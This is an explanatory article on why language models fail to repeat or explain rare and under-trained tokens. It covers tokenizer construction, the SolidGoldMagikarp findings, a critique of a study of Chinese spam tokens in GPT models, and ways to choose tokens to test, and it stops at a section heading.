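# Testing whether language models can explain and repeat rare or abnormal tokens

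## Why a model can fail on its own vocabulary

A large language model is a program that continues text. It handles text in *tokens*, units that range from a single byte to a whole phrase, each with a unique number called its *token ID*. The fixed list of tokens that a model can read and write is its *vocabulary*. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 50,257 entries in its vocabulary, and some models of 2026 have more than 260,000. Researchers who check whole vocabularies keep finding tokens on which the model fails. It writes a different word when asked to copy the token, or describes something else when asked what the token means.

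Two simple tests expose tokens that a model handles badly. In the *interpretation task*, a tester asks the model what a given token means. In the *repetition task*, the tester asks it to return the token verbatim, once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, ran both tests on Chinese web-spam phrases in GPT models and took the results as measures of "internal comprehension" and "external generation capability". Such results are hard to interpret. A model can give a wrong answer because the token hardly occurred in training, because it doesn't know the subject, or because the scoring rule is strict, and a right answer may take less understanding than it seems to. To work out what each result shows, a tester first needs to know how a token gets into the vocabulary and how training affects it.

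### From text to token IDs

The *tokenizer* is a separate program that cuts text into tokens from the vocabulary and looks up their IDs. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the tokenizer of recent GPT models keeps the common words in a sentence whole but cuts the last word, "indivisible", into "indiv" and "isible". A space usually belongs to the token after it, so " token" with a leading space and "token" without one are different entries with different IDs. The model receives only the IDs, not the letters.

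Most current tokenizers are built with *byte-pair encoding*. This procedure starts from the smallest units, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In a toy corpus where "tree" occurs four times, "three" twice, and "red" and "the" once each, the starting vocabulary is the five letters t, r, e, h and d.

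| Step | Most frequent pair (count) | New token | How the four words now split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r + e (7) | re | t·re·e, t·h·re·e, re·d, t·h·e |
| 2 | re + e (6) | ree | t·ree, t·h·ree, re·d, t·h·e |
| 3 | t + ree (4) | tree | tree, t·h·ree, re·d, t·h·e |
| 4 | t + h (3) | th | tree, th·ree, re·d, th·e |
| 5 | th + ree (2) | three | tree, three, re·d, th·e |

At step 2, "ree" was the best merge available and occurred six times in the corpus. By step 5, all six occurrences had been merged into "tree" or "three". The procedure never deletes tokens, so "ree" stays in the vocabulary even though the finished tokenizer no longer produces it anywhere in this corpus. If a user then types "reed", the tokenizer applies its merges in order and outputs "ree" and "d", so a model trained on the toy corpus receives a token that never appeared in its training data.

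Leftovers of this kind are called *fragment tokens*, and real vocabularies contain many of them. *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) gives the example "entucky", which almost never occurs outside "Kentucky". *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists " includ", " delet" and " tremend" in the tokenizer of the Qwen models, along with 莫名其, the first three characters of a four-character Chinese idiom and meaningless without the last. In the six tokenizers it examined, between 4% and 10% of the English tokens were fragments, though the figure depends on the cut-off. For Gemma 3, it is 15.6% under a looser rule and 10.4% under the paper's preferred one. Because most real tokenizers start from bytes instead of letters, and a Chinese character usually takes three bytes, a fragment can even be part of a character.

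Most fragments do limited harm. Sun and colleagues altered 10,000 quiz questions so that each contained a fragment. For instance, the misspelling "asssembly" produces the rare token "sembly". Qwen3-8B's score on the questions fell by 1.78 points. It still fell by 0.82 points with the fragments removed from the tokenizer, so perhaps half of the loss came from the tokens and the rest from the typos.

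### What training does to a token that never appears

A model stores two lists of numbers for every token. The *input embedding* is what the model uses to read the token: the ID picks out the list, and the layers of the network work on those numbers. The *output embedding* serves to score the token as a candidate for the next position. Write $h$ for the vector that the last layer produces and $u_i$ for the output embedding of token $i$. The score and the probability of that token are then

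$$z_i = u_i \cdot h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Both lists start as more or less random numbers, which training has to make useful. On the input side, training corrects an embedding only when its token occurs in the text. If the token never occurs, its embedding keeps its initial values. But many developers apply *weight decay*, which shrinks a model's numbers at every step and can pull the unused embedding towards zero. Either way, the network receives a vector that contains no information about the token's spelling or meaning.

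The output side works differently, because every training step involves the scores of all tokens, including the absent ones. In plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, one step changes the output embedding by

$$\Delta u_i = -\eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,h,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ really came next and 0 if it did not. For an absent token $y_i$ is always 0, so each step subtracts a little of $h$ from $u_i$, and the score drifts down. All absent tokens get much the same push. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, expect them to end up pointing in a similar direction, which lets the model give very low scores to everything that is never the right answer. Some models use a single list for both purposes (*tied* embeddings). There the push on the output side also moves the numbers used for reading, but it adds no information about the token's text.

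A token in this state is *under-trained*, meaning the model saw it rarely or never in training. Outsiders can rarely check this directly because most developers keep their training data private. OLMo is an open model, so Land and Bartolo could count how often each token occurred in the first pass of its training and compare the counts with the embeddings. Tokens that never occurred had input embeddings near zero, and the counts matched the embeddings across ten orders of magnitude. This is good evidence for the account above, at least for models that apply weight decay in the same way. Two related families, GPT-NeoX and Pythia, apply it only to the weights in use, so their unseen tokens keep small but non-zero embeddings.

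### The discovery of 2023

The question of how a string can get into a vocabulary and then fail to turn up in training arose by accident. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) sorted the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J (an independent model with the same tokenizer) into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each. They expected tokens typical of each cluster but kept getting the same few strange strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT, which then ran on a descendant of GPT-3, to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", it answered "distribute" to the first and "182" to the second.

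They then ran the repetition task on all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, putting each into a prompt for a GPT-3 model and dropping those it copied, ignoring differences of case and quotation marks. They gave the few thousand that remained to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it failed to repeat 374. They called about 133 of these "truly weird". These were tokens on which the models stalled, produced unrelated words, or in some cases insulted the user. The other 241 were "merely confused", and many of them were fragments. ChatGPT returned "website" for "bsite" and "sovereignty" for "ignty". An embedding that training had left random could hardly lead to "sovereignty", so the model must have learned something about these tokens, and the trouble lay in producing them alone.

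Rumbelow and Watkins suggested, as a partial explanation, that OpenAI may have built the tokenizer on raw web text and trained the models on a cleaner selection. Many of the odd strings seemed to come from shop websites, game logs and Reddit threads. Their later post *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traced some of the strings to Adinida, Smartstocks and davidjl123, Reddit users who had posted ever-larger whole numbers to a counting forum. The tokenizer had cut davidjl123 to " davidjl". Without OpenAI's training data, though, Rumbelow and Watkins could not confirm their explanation.

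### A tokenizer built on other text

Land and Bartolo provided a comparison that tests the guess. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its tokenizer on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and trained the model on the Pile too. OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer but trained their model on different text. For each model, Land and Bartolo took the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious embeddings and counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% in prompts designed to make repetition almost certain. GPT-NeoX 20B had 10 confirmed tokens out of 993, while OLMo 7B had 178. Model size does not explain the gap, since Pythia 6.7B, which shares GPT-NeoX's tokenizer and is about as large as OLMo 7B, had 14.

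Models that share the GPT-2 tokenizer also differ in which tokens are under-trained. The two tested versions of GPT-2 had 49 and 67 confirmed under-trained tokens, while GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which reuse its tokenizer, had 200 and 103. The well-known token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. Whether a token is under-trained therefore depends on the model, so a list of bad tokens from one model provides only candidates to test in another.

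A single file can cause a mismatch if it repeats a string often enough for the tokenizer to make it a token. In StarCoder2, a model for program code whose tokenizer data is public, Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German tokens to one file of solutions for a word game. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that variable names and their parts made up 44% of the under-trained tokens in a smaller StarCoder2 model, and attributes this to tokenizers that fit large code repositories too closely. Tokens can also go untrained when developers clean the two sets of text differently, for example by removing a control character from the model's training text but not from the tokenizer's.

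By 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, and newer GPT models have different vocabularies, but recent models still fail on some of their own tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, ran a repetition task on every token of ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), including the current Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Between 6.8% and 9.6% of the tokens in each vocabulary failed. They also show that a model can get a token's meaning wrong. Given "fort awesome", which the tokenizer splits into ordinary tokens, a model described an icon library, but given "fortawesome", which is a single token, it described a game about building forts.

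### Rare words, rare tokens, under-trained tokens and glitch tokens

Those percentages are far above the 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary that Land and Bartolo typically confirmed as severely under-trained in 2024 models. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Tang and colleagues required every byte to match, so a dropped leading space presumably counts as a failure. The two figures also measure different things, though the literature often uses one word for both. Four terms therefore need separate definitions.

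| Term | What it describes | How to establish it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | a string in a language | count words in text | a made-up string of letters and digits |
| Rare token | a vocabulary entry, relative to a body of text | count tokens in that text | "entucky" in English text |
| Under-trained token | a vocabulary entry in one model's training | training data, or traces in the embeddings | " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J |
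| Glitch token | one model's failure on a stated test | run the test | "bsite" in ChatGPT's repetition task, 2023 |

A model may have no trouble with a rare word if the word's tokens are common. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, showed GPT-J three examples of copying and then gave it a string to copy. It copied all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens. The nonsense strings can rarely have been written before, so difficulty with unfamiliar text in general cannot explain the failures on anomalous tokens.

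A model can also fail on a common token, so a failure does not prove that a token is rare. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that tokens the tested models got wrong made up over 2% of the text in three real-world datasets, which together contain more than 700 million tokens. Land and Bartolo found clear signs in the embeddings of Jamba, a 2024 model from AI21, that its training had included the special token that marks the start of a text. Yet the highest probability Jamba gave this token in their repetition prompts was about one in a hundred million. A start marker occurs constantly as input but is never the right next token, so a model can learn to process it without learning to output it.

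The opposite case, an under-trained token that passes, seems less common but does occur. *Glitch Token Catalog* lists the GPT-2 tokens that appear least often in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and reports tests of many of them, in which most, but not all, behaved as glitch tokens. The number of glitch tokens found also depends on the test. Of Qwen3.8-27B's 248,320 tokens, 16,884 failed Tang and colleagues' repetition task, while 29,451 failed at least one of repetition, spelling and counting characters.

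## A study that used both tests: Chinese spam phrases in GPT models

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Within days, Chinese speakers noticed that many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from lottery sites, betting sites and other web spam. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes an MIT Technology Review report that Chinese spam websites had polluted the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer. OpenAI kept the vocabulary for its next models, including o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

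Zhang and colleagues published their study of these tokens in August 2025. They mainly wanted to use the vocabulary to estimate how much spam OpenAI's training data contains, but they also asked ten GPT models to explain and repeat the phrases.

### Labelling the tokens

The study focuses on long Chinese tokens, those with more than two Chinese characters. Six researchers with doctorates in subjects from philosophy to computer science first agreed to define a *polluted Chinese token* as one whose content is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese. Six undergraduates then joined them to label the tokens. All twelve were native Chinese speakers.

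The characters alone often don't reveal what a phrase is for. 北京赛车, literally "Beijing racing car", looks like a reference to motor sport but is a lottery game. Labellers who recognised a phrase could classify it at once. Otherwise they searched Google for the exact phrase in a private browser window, and chose the gambling or adult label if at least three of the first five results matched that category. They put phrases that remained unclear in a category called "anomalous".

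The team judged 773 of the long Chinese tokens to be polluted, or 46.6%.

| Category | Tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 27.7% | 天天中彩票, "win the lottery every day" |
| Adult content | 219 | 13.2% | omitted here |
| Online video | 47 | 2.8% | 在线观看, "watch online" |
| Anomalous | 34 | 2.1% | 给主人留下些什么吧, "leave something for the master" |
| Online game | 14 | 0.8% | 传奇私服, an unofficial server for the game *Legend* |

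These labels describe what a phrase is about, not how often it appeared in a model's training data or how well the model handles it. The group also mixes phrases that any reader of Chinese understands, such as "watch online", with ones that mean nothing to most people, such as the name of an offshore betting site. Zhang and colleagues told labellers that no label was absolutely correct and asked for their own understanding, but don't report how often the labellers agreed.

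If 773 tokens make up 46.6% of the long Chinese tokens, there must be about 1,660 in total, but a screenshot of the labelling page shows only 923 tokens of three or more characters. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could considerably change the share of polluted tokens but doesn't directly affect the test scores.

### The prompts and the scoring

Zhang and colleagues wrote all their prompts in Chinese. For the interpretation task, they asked the model to explain the meaning of the following content and then gave the token, with no surrounding sentence and no hint that the phrase might be an advertisement.

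DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, judged the explanations. For each answer, it received the token and the GPT model's explanation. Its instructions were to reply only "True" if the explanation completely matched the token's meaning and only "False" otherwise, so a half-right explanation counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3 for its strong Chinese and because its vocabulary contains none of GPT-4o's polluted tokens. A judge that shared GPT-4o's vocabulary might misread the phrases it was marking. However, DeepSeek-V3 had no reference answer, so every mark depends on what it knows about the phrase.

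For the repetition task, Zhang and colleagues asked the model to repeat everything in a given text, including symbols and spaces. They used a *one-shot* prompt, which contains a single worked example. The example was the string `, "Hello, World!` followed by an exact copy, and the token came next in the same layout. The stray comma and unclosed quotation mark show the model that it mustn't tidy up the text. The example also discourages the model from adding a remark such as "Sure, here it is", which would spoil an otherwise perfect copy. The researchers scored the answers by exact match, character for character.

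### Results for ten models

The control tokens in both tasks were Chinese tokens that the team had labelled as normal. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the drop, in percentage points, from normal to polluted tokens.

| Model | Repetition: normal | Polluted | Loss | Interpretation: normal | Polluted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.1 | 72.2 | 13.9 |
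| GPT-4o | 96.0 | 54.2 | 41.8 | 88.0 | 43.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.1 | 60.3 | 36.8 | 81.8 | 47.9 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.0 | 35.4 | 55.6 | 84.8 | 31.2 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.0 | 39.1 | 54.9 | 88.6 | 34.5 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 92.9 | 46.0 | 46.9 | 86.3 | 33.7 | 52.6 |
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 46.7 | 47.6 | 85.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| o3-mini | 89.6 | 33.1 | 56.5 | 89.0 | 30.7 | 58.3 |
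| o4-mini | 92.6 | 36.8 | 55.8 | 91.4 | 39.7 | 51.7 |

The nine models other than GPT-4-turbo use the polluted vocabulary. On average, they lost 49.9 points on interpretation and 49.0 on repetition. In screenshots from May 2025, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 all failed to repeat "leave something for the master". They also failed to explain 大发展有限公司官网, which looks like the name of a company's official website but which Zhang and colleagues treat as a gambling phrase. According to the researchers, the wrong explanations were nonsense and the wrong copies were unrelated text.

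The larger models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, lost 34 to 45 points on each task, while the smaller versions lost 47 to 58. Three of the small ones (o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) are *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The extra steps didn't visibly help, as these models lost about as much as GPT-4o-mini and the two small versions of GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues didn't report results for the full-sized o1 or o3, so reasoning might still help a larger model.

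Every model with the new vocabulary also failed to copy some normal tokens, with o3-mini having the highest failure rate at 10.4%. GPT-4-turbo made no mistakes under the same prompt, so the task itself must be easy enough for a capable model. Either some of the "normal" tokens also cause trouble, or the newer models sometimes departed from the required format. The totals don't show which explanation is right, or whether the same polluted tokens failed both tests.

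### What the comparison with GPT-4-turbo adds

A large loss on polluted tokens doesn't by itself show that the tokens caused it. The phrases may be so obscure that a model would fail to explain them however the tokenizer split them. GPT-4-turbo provides a way to check this because its older vocabulary contains none of the polluted tokens. It reads 天天中彩票 as smaller tokens that also occur in ordinary Chinese.

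GPT-4-turbo probably splits most of the normal phrases into several tokens too. Llama 3's vocabulary includes the 100,000 or so tokens in GPT-4's, plus 28,000 others. The study's percentages imply that Llama 3 has only about 104 long Chinese tokens, so GPT-4-turbo can't have more than that. GPT-4-turbo's loss of 13.9 points on interpretation therefore roughly measures how much harder the polluted phrases are to explain, apart from any trouble with single tokens.

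Some of the phrases are hard to explain. 菲律宾申博 is the name of an offshore betting site, "Philippine Sunbet", but 申博 can also be short for applying for a doctorate. Zhang and colleagues note that mainstream Chinese internet services redirect searches for the phrase to PhD applications in the Philippines. A model could read every character correctly and still explain the phrase as being about PhD applications.

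To remove this difficulty from GPT-4o's result, subtract GPT-4-turbo's loss from GPT-4o's. With $N$ for the score on normal tokens and $P$ for the score on polluted ones, the remainder is

$$D = (N_{\text{4o}} - P_{\text{4o}}) - (N_{\text{turbo}} - P_{\text{turbo}}).$$

This gives 44.3 − 13.9 = 30.4 points for interpretation and 41.8 − 0 = 41.8 points for repetition. On this estimate, something other than the difficulty of the phrases accounts for about two thirds of GPT-4o's loss on interpretation and all of its loss on repetition.

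The tokenizer may not explain the whole remainder, because the two models differ in other ways. OpenAI trained them at different times, on unpublished data, and possibly with different methods. If it removed more gambling spam from GPT-4o's training data than from GPT-4-turbo's, GPT-4o would have learned less about gambling sites even if its tokenizer split their names into small pieces. Some of the 30.4 points would then reflect missing knowledge. GPT-4o may also have learned to describe gambling in vaguer terms, which a judge that requires a complete match would mark down.

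The repetition result is harder to explain in these ways, because copying a phrase doesn't require knowing what it refers to. Rumbelow and Watkins found that even GPT-J, a much weaker model, could copy nonsense strings made of ordinary tokens, so GPT-4o should be able to copy five common Chinese characters that reach it as separate tokens. The 41.8 points are therefore good evidence of a problem with the tokens, although a firm conclusion would need a test that changes the tokens and keeps the model the same.

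### How precise the scores are

Zhang and colleagues don't state how many tokens they tested, how they chose the normal ones, or how many times they asked about each. They also don't give the sampling settings, which control how much a model's answers vary between runs. They mention only that repeating a query produces different but similar output.

Suppose that they tested all 773 polluted tokens once. The usual 95% interval for a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $n$ items is

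$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

GPT-4o scored 43.7% on interpretation. With $\hat p = 0.437$ and $n = 773$, the 95% margin of error is $1.96 \times 0.0178$, or about 3.5 points, which gives an interval from 40.2% to 47.2%. The margin would be 6.9 points with 200 tokens and 9.7 with 100. A loss of more than 40 points is far larger than any of these margins, but the gap between GPT-4o's 43.7% and GPT-4.1's 46.2% is too small to rank the two models.

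The supposition is probably wrong, because some of the scores can't come from one pass over 773 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano scored 33.7% on interpretation, but 260 correct answers would make 33.6% and 261 would make 33.8%. Three other scores on polluted tokens don't match any whole number of correct answers either (28.9% for o1-mini, and repetition scores of 36.8% for o4-mini and 46.0% for GPT-4.1-nano). Zhang and colleagues may have averaged several runs, left out some answers, or tested a different number of tokens.

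The formula also treats the tokens as independent, which they aren't. Besides 天天中彩票, the vocabulary contains 和天天中彩票 ("and win the lottery every day") and 天天中彩票能 (the same slogan followed by "can"). A model that fails on one of these is likely to fail on the others, so 773 such tokens provide less information than 773 unrelated ones, and the true margin is wider than 3.5 points. Since the 773 are all the polluted tokens the team found in this vocabulary, the interval is useful mainly for judging how well the result would apply to similar tokens.

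### Did the models see these tokens in training?

The phrases must have been common in the text used to build the tokenizer, or they wouldn't have become tokens. People disagree about whether they were also in the text OpenAI trained the models on.

Zhang and colleagues assume that GPT models saw the phrases in *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text collected mostly from the web. They also assume that the phrases were missing from the later stages, in which developers train the model on selected material such as example conversations. If so, the model would have learned which spam phrases occur together, but not how to respond when a user asks about one. As evidence, they report that a GPT model given a polluted token tends to produce other, related polluted tokens. They also found a Chinese news page with normal articles in the middle and spam at the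 top and bottom, where one gambling token, 大发快三, occurs 67 times.

Their first observation is the stronger evidence, because a model that had never seen the tokens could hardly have learned which ones belong together, though Zhang and colleagues don't say how often they observed this. The news page shows only how a spam phrase can become frequent enough to enter a vocabulary, and it comes from mC4, a public collection of web text that OpenAI isn't known to have used. The account also doesn't explain why GPT-4o copies 96% of the normal Chinese tokens. Many of those must also be rare or absent in the later training stages, which use far less text than pre-training.

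The rival explanation is that OpenAI filtered out the spam after building the tokenizer, which would leave the polluted tokens under-trained. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested the same explanation for the strange tokens of 2023. Cleaning can remove enough spam to have this effect. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured pollution in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and in 11 open collections of Chinese text. Counting only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, they found that pollution made up between 35% and 80% of the Chinese part of Common Crawl, depending on the year. In five of the more carefully selected collections it was below 1%, although none was free of it. The figure for mC4 was 25%, the second highest of the 11, so a page from mC4 is a poor guide to what a cleaned training set contains.

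The order of the vocabulary can't settle the dispute. Byte-pair encoding adds the most frequent combinations first, so a low token ID indicates a frequent phrase. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, 北京赛车怎么, the beginning of a question about the lottery game, has ID 104,937, while 您好, a polite "hello", has ID 188,633. Zhang and colleagues used this relationship to estimate how often polluted phrases occur. Their estimate for mC4 was 3.13% of the Chinese text, compared with 2.14% from a direct count, but they had built the tokenizer for that test on mC4. For GPT-4o, the method estimates how often the phrases occur in the text used to build the tokenizer, which may not be the text OpenAI trained the model on.

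The test scores are better evidence. GPT-4o copied 54.2% of the polluted tokens exactly and gave explanations that the judge accepted for 43.7%. If its tokenizer passed each phrase to the model as a single token, which Zhang and colleagues don't report checking, the model must have learned something about the tokens it got right, because an untrained embedding can't supply the characters of a phrase like 天天中彩票. In that case, complete filtering can't explain the results for all 773 tokens, though it might explain some of the tokens the model failed on.

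### What the embeddings of gpt-oss suggest

Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4o's embeddings, but in August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with the same vocabulary. Researchers can use these models' weights to see which tokens have unusual embeddings, although the results differ between the input and output embeddings.

The simplest measure on the input side is the length of each embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). About 936 tokens have embeddings with a length close to 2. Nearly all of these are reserved entries that OpenAI has not used or single bytes that rarely or never occur in valid text. The gambling tokens have much longer embeddings. The length is 207.7 for 彩娱乐彩票 ("color entertainment lottery") and 206.6 for 天天好彩票 ("daily good lottery"), not far below the 233.2 for the English word "The". If weight decay shrank the embeddings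 of unused tokens, these gambling tokens must have been used. None of the polluted Chinese tokens is in the group near 2, so the same reasoning would apply to all of them.

This reading has drawn objections. An embedding's length depends on many things besides how often its token occurs, and the longest embeddings in gpt-oss belong to a mixture of common English words, Chinese spam and words from small languages such as Abkhaz, so a long embedding can't show that a token was common. The argument also assumes that weight decay acted on unused embeddings and that gpt-oss uses separate embeddings for input and output. OpenAI hasn't described its training in enough detail to confirm the first assumption. Still, the reserved tokens provide a comparison within the same model. Gambling tokens that never occurred should have embeddings similar to those of the reserved tokens, unless OpenAI gave the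 two groups different starting values.

The output embeddings point the other way. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analysed those of the larger gpt-oss model with *singular value decomposition*, which breaks a table of numbers into separate directions and ranks them by strength. Write $s_k$ for the strength of direction $k$ and $a_{vk}$ for the part that token $v$ has in it. The token's score is then

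$$\text{score}(v) = \sum_k s_k\,|a_{vk}|.$$

A token with a low score contributes little to the directions the model uses most to choose its next token. The average score was 9.95. Reserved entries scored lowest, at about 0.63, followed by a dense cluster of Chinese lottery and gambling phrases at about 0.87. Miyashita concludes that such tokens were under-represented in training, but hasn't yet compared the scores with behavioural test results, and warns that a low score may belong to a rare but harmless token.

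The same analysis also resolves the objection about shared lists. No output embedding can be longer than the greatest strength $s_k$, which is 21.76, so the embeddings with lengths above 200 must belong to a separate list.

Both findings would fit tokens that appeared in training, but rarely. A few occurrences may be enough to move a token's input embedding well away from those of unused tokens, while on the output side the token is still almost always a wrong answer. The truth would then lie between the two accounts, with a filter that removed most of the spam but let some through. This is a guess, and it applies primarily to gpt-oss. Models with the same vocabulary can have different under-trained tokens, so the embeddings of gpt-oss are only indirect evidence about GPT-4o.

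### GPT-5 and later models

GPT-5, released in August 2025, still had trouble with its vocabulary. When asked to repeat ауааԥсыра, the Abkhaz word for "population", it returned a word in Malayalam, a language of southern India, that apparently means "people". The model had evidently learned something about the token's meaning but couldn't reproduce its spelling. One example can't show how common such failures are.

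A small interpretation test asked GPT-5 to translate 49 Chinese tokens into English and name their language, with four attempts per token. The tokens were chosen because their input embeddings in gpt-oss are among the longest. GPT-5 succeeded all four times on 18 tokens, failed all four times on 19, and had mixed results on the other 12. For example, it succeeded every time on 棋牌游戏官网 ("official site for card and board games") but never on 天天中彩票能. Anthropic's Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, got every token right, so the phrases weren't too difficult to translate. The GPT models also tended to do better on phrases that appear more often in searches of GitHub, a site for sharing program code (a rank correlation of 0.45). This again suggests that OpenAI's training data contained some of the phrases but few or no examples of others. The scores aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 43.7%,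 because the tokens, the question and the marking all differed.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an interpretation or repetition test of these tokens on a GPT model later than GPT-5. There are only reports of later models producing the phrases unprompted. *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* (Ryan_Rosztoczy1, 2026), a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes how Codex, the company's coding assistant, inserted Chinese gambling phrases into messages and code. Other users posted similar output from GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Chat. In their logs, variants of 天天中彩票 appear where the model should have called a tool, that is, sent a structured request to another program. One user saw the problem only in long sessions and found that the previous version of Codex didn't have it on the same task.

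Several users on the forum blamed polluted training data, which may be right, but there is another possible explanation. In the logs, the gambling phrases appear alongside words in Thai, Armenian and Gujarati, much like the mixture among the tokens with the longest embeddings in gpt-oss. If the output embeddings of rarely used tokens all point in a similar direction, as Land and Bartolo expect for tokens absent from training, then an unusual internal state could raise all their scores at once, and the model might produce lottery slogans that hardly ever appeared in its training data.

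## Choosing the tokens to test and the tokens to compare them with

Zhang and colleagues chose their tokens by reading them. That suits a study of Chinese spam, but a tester looking for tokens that a model handles badly can't rely on guessing what those tokens look like. With any method, the tester first has to remove vocabulary entries that can't appear in a prompt. The tester also needs a comparison group, because a failure rate means little without knowing how often the model fails on ordinary tokens.

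### Removing tokens that can't be tested as text

Testers usually paste a token into a prompt as text, but some tokens can't be typed because they contain only part of a character, such as the first two of the three bytes in 天. *TokEval* (2026) points out that these tokens aren't necessarily a mistake, because some tokenizers need them to represent characters that have no token of their own.

*Special tokens* have a technical function, such as marking the start of a text, and software often strips them from user input. Developers also call them control tokens, which is confusing in an experiment, where *control tokens* are ordinary tokens tested the same way for comparison.

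Other entries look like normal text, but the tokenizer never outputs them. To find these *unreachable tokens*, decode the token to a string, tokenize the string, and check that the result is the same single ID. Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, count the tokens in a vocabulary $V$ that fail:

$$\text{STT} = \sum_{t \in V} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{tokenize}(t) \neq [t]\right].$$

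The toy tokenizer built from "tree", "three", "red" and "the" can illustrate both outcomes. Its first two merges are r + e and re + e. Suppose a developer also adds "hree" to the vocabulary by hand, without a merge that produces it.

| Step | "ree" | "hree" |
|---|---|---|
| Decode and split into letters | r·e·e | h·r·e·e |
| Merge r + e | re·e | h·re·e |
| Merge re + e | ree | h·ree |
| Result | the same single token: passes | two other tokens: fails |

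Real vocabularies contain similar cases. Llama 2's vocabulary has a token for every byte, including the byte for the letter A, and a separate token for the character A. The byte token decodes to "A", but the tokenizer turns "A" into the character token, so the byte token fails. In Command R, a 2024 model from Cohere, Land and Bartolo found more than 1,400 unreachable emoji that the developers had added by hand. Unreachable tokens are also common when developers extend a vocabulary for a new language by adding tokens from a second tokenizer. Purason and colleagues tried this with four tokenizers and 70 languages, and an average of 3.6% to 10.5% of the added tokens were unreachable, depending on the tokenizer and the number added.

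The check can wrongly reject tokens or wrongly accept them. Some tokenizers treat the start of a text differently, for instance by adding a space, so a token can fail only because it comes first. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) puts the mark « in front of every token to keep the conditions the same. Other tokenizers, including Llama 3's, can skip the merges and directly output a vocabulary entry that matches a whole chunk of text. With this setting on, every token passes and the check is meaningless, but turning it off makes the check reject some tokens that Llama 3 produces in normal use.

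A pass shows only that the token could occur. Tokenizers split text into chunks before merging. StableLM 2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the multi-digit tokens carried over from an older vocabulary shouldn't appear in any prompt. The safest final check is to tokenize the complete prompt and look for the token's ID in the output.

Land and Bartolo exclude partial characters because they can't build prompts for them automatically. Tang and colleagues keep them, using whatever part of the token decodes to text, or asking for individual bytes in the spelling and counting tasks. This is another reason the two teams' failure rates aren't comparable. With an open-weight model, a tester can also bypass the tokenizer and feed in any token ID directly, but a failure on an unreachable token matters little if users can't trigger it by typing.

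### Testing everything or making a selection

The most thorough approach is to test every remaining token, as Tang and colleagues did. Their ten models have 1.84 million vocabulary entries between them, so the three tasks required about 5.5 million answers. Testing everything avoids selection bias and gives the failure rate for the whole vocabulary. It is practical for a repetition task run on the tester's own hardware, because the answers are short and a program can mark them. An interpretation task takes more computation because each answer is longer and a judge model has to mark it.

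Selecting tokens by content needs far fewer calls, and it works for closed models if their vocabulary is public. However, the results apply only to the selected category, so Zhang and colleagues' study can't show whether GPT-4o has as much trouble with, say, variable names from program code. The category also doesn't reliably predict failure, since GPT-4o copied more than half of the polluted tokens correctly.

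The structure of a vocabulary can also suggest tokens to test. A long token contained in an even longer one is likely to be a leftover fragment. In 2024, Land and Bartolo looked for such tokens in the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude 2, where, for example, "TrileptonPatTuple" is contained in "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Some of these candidates caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to affect the Claude 3 models, which apparently had a different tokenizer. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Land and Bartolo took candidates from open-weight models with a related vocabulary. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed on many of them, including " ForCanBeConverted" and "$PostalCodesNL".

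### Screening by embeddings

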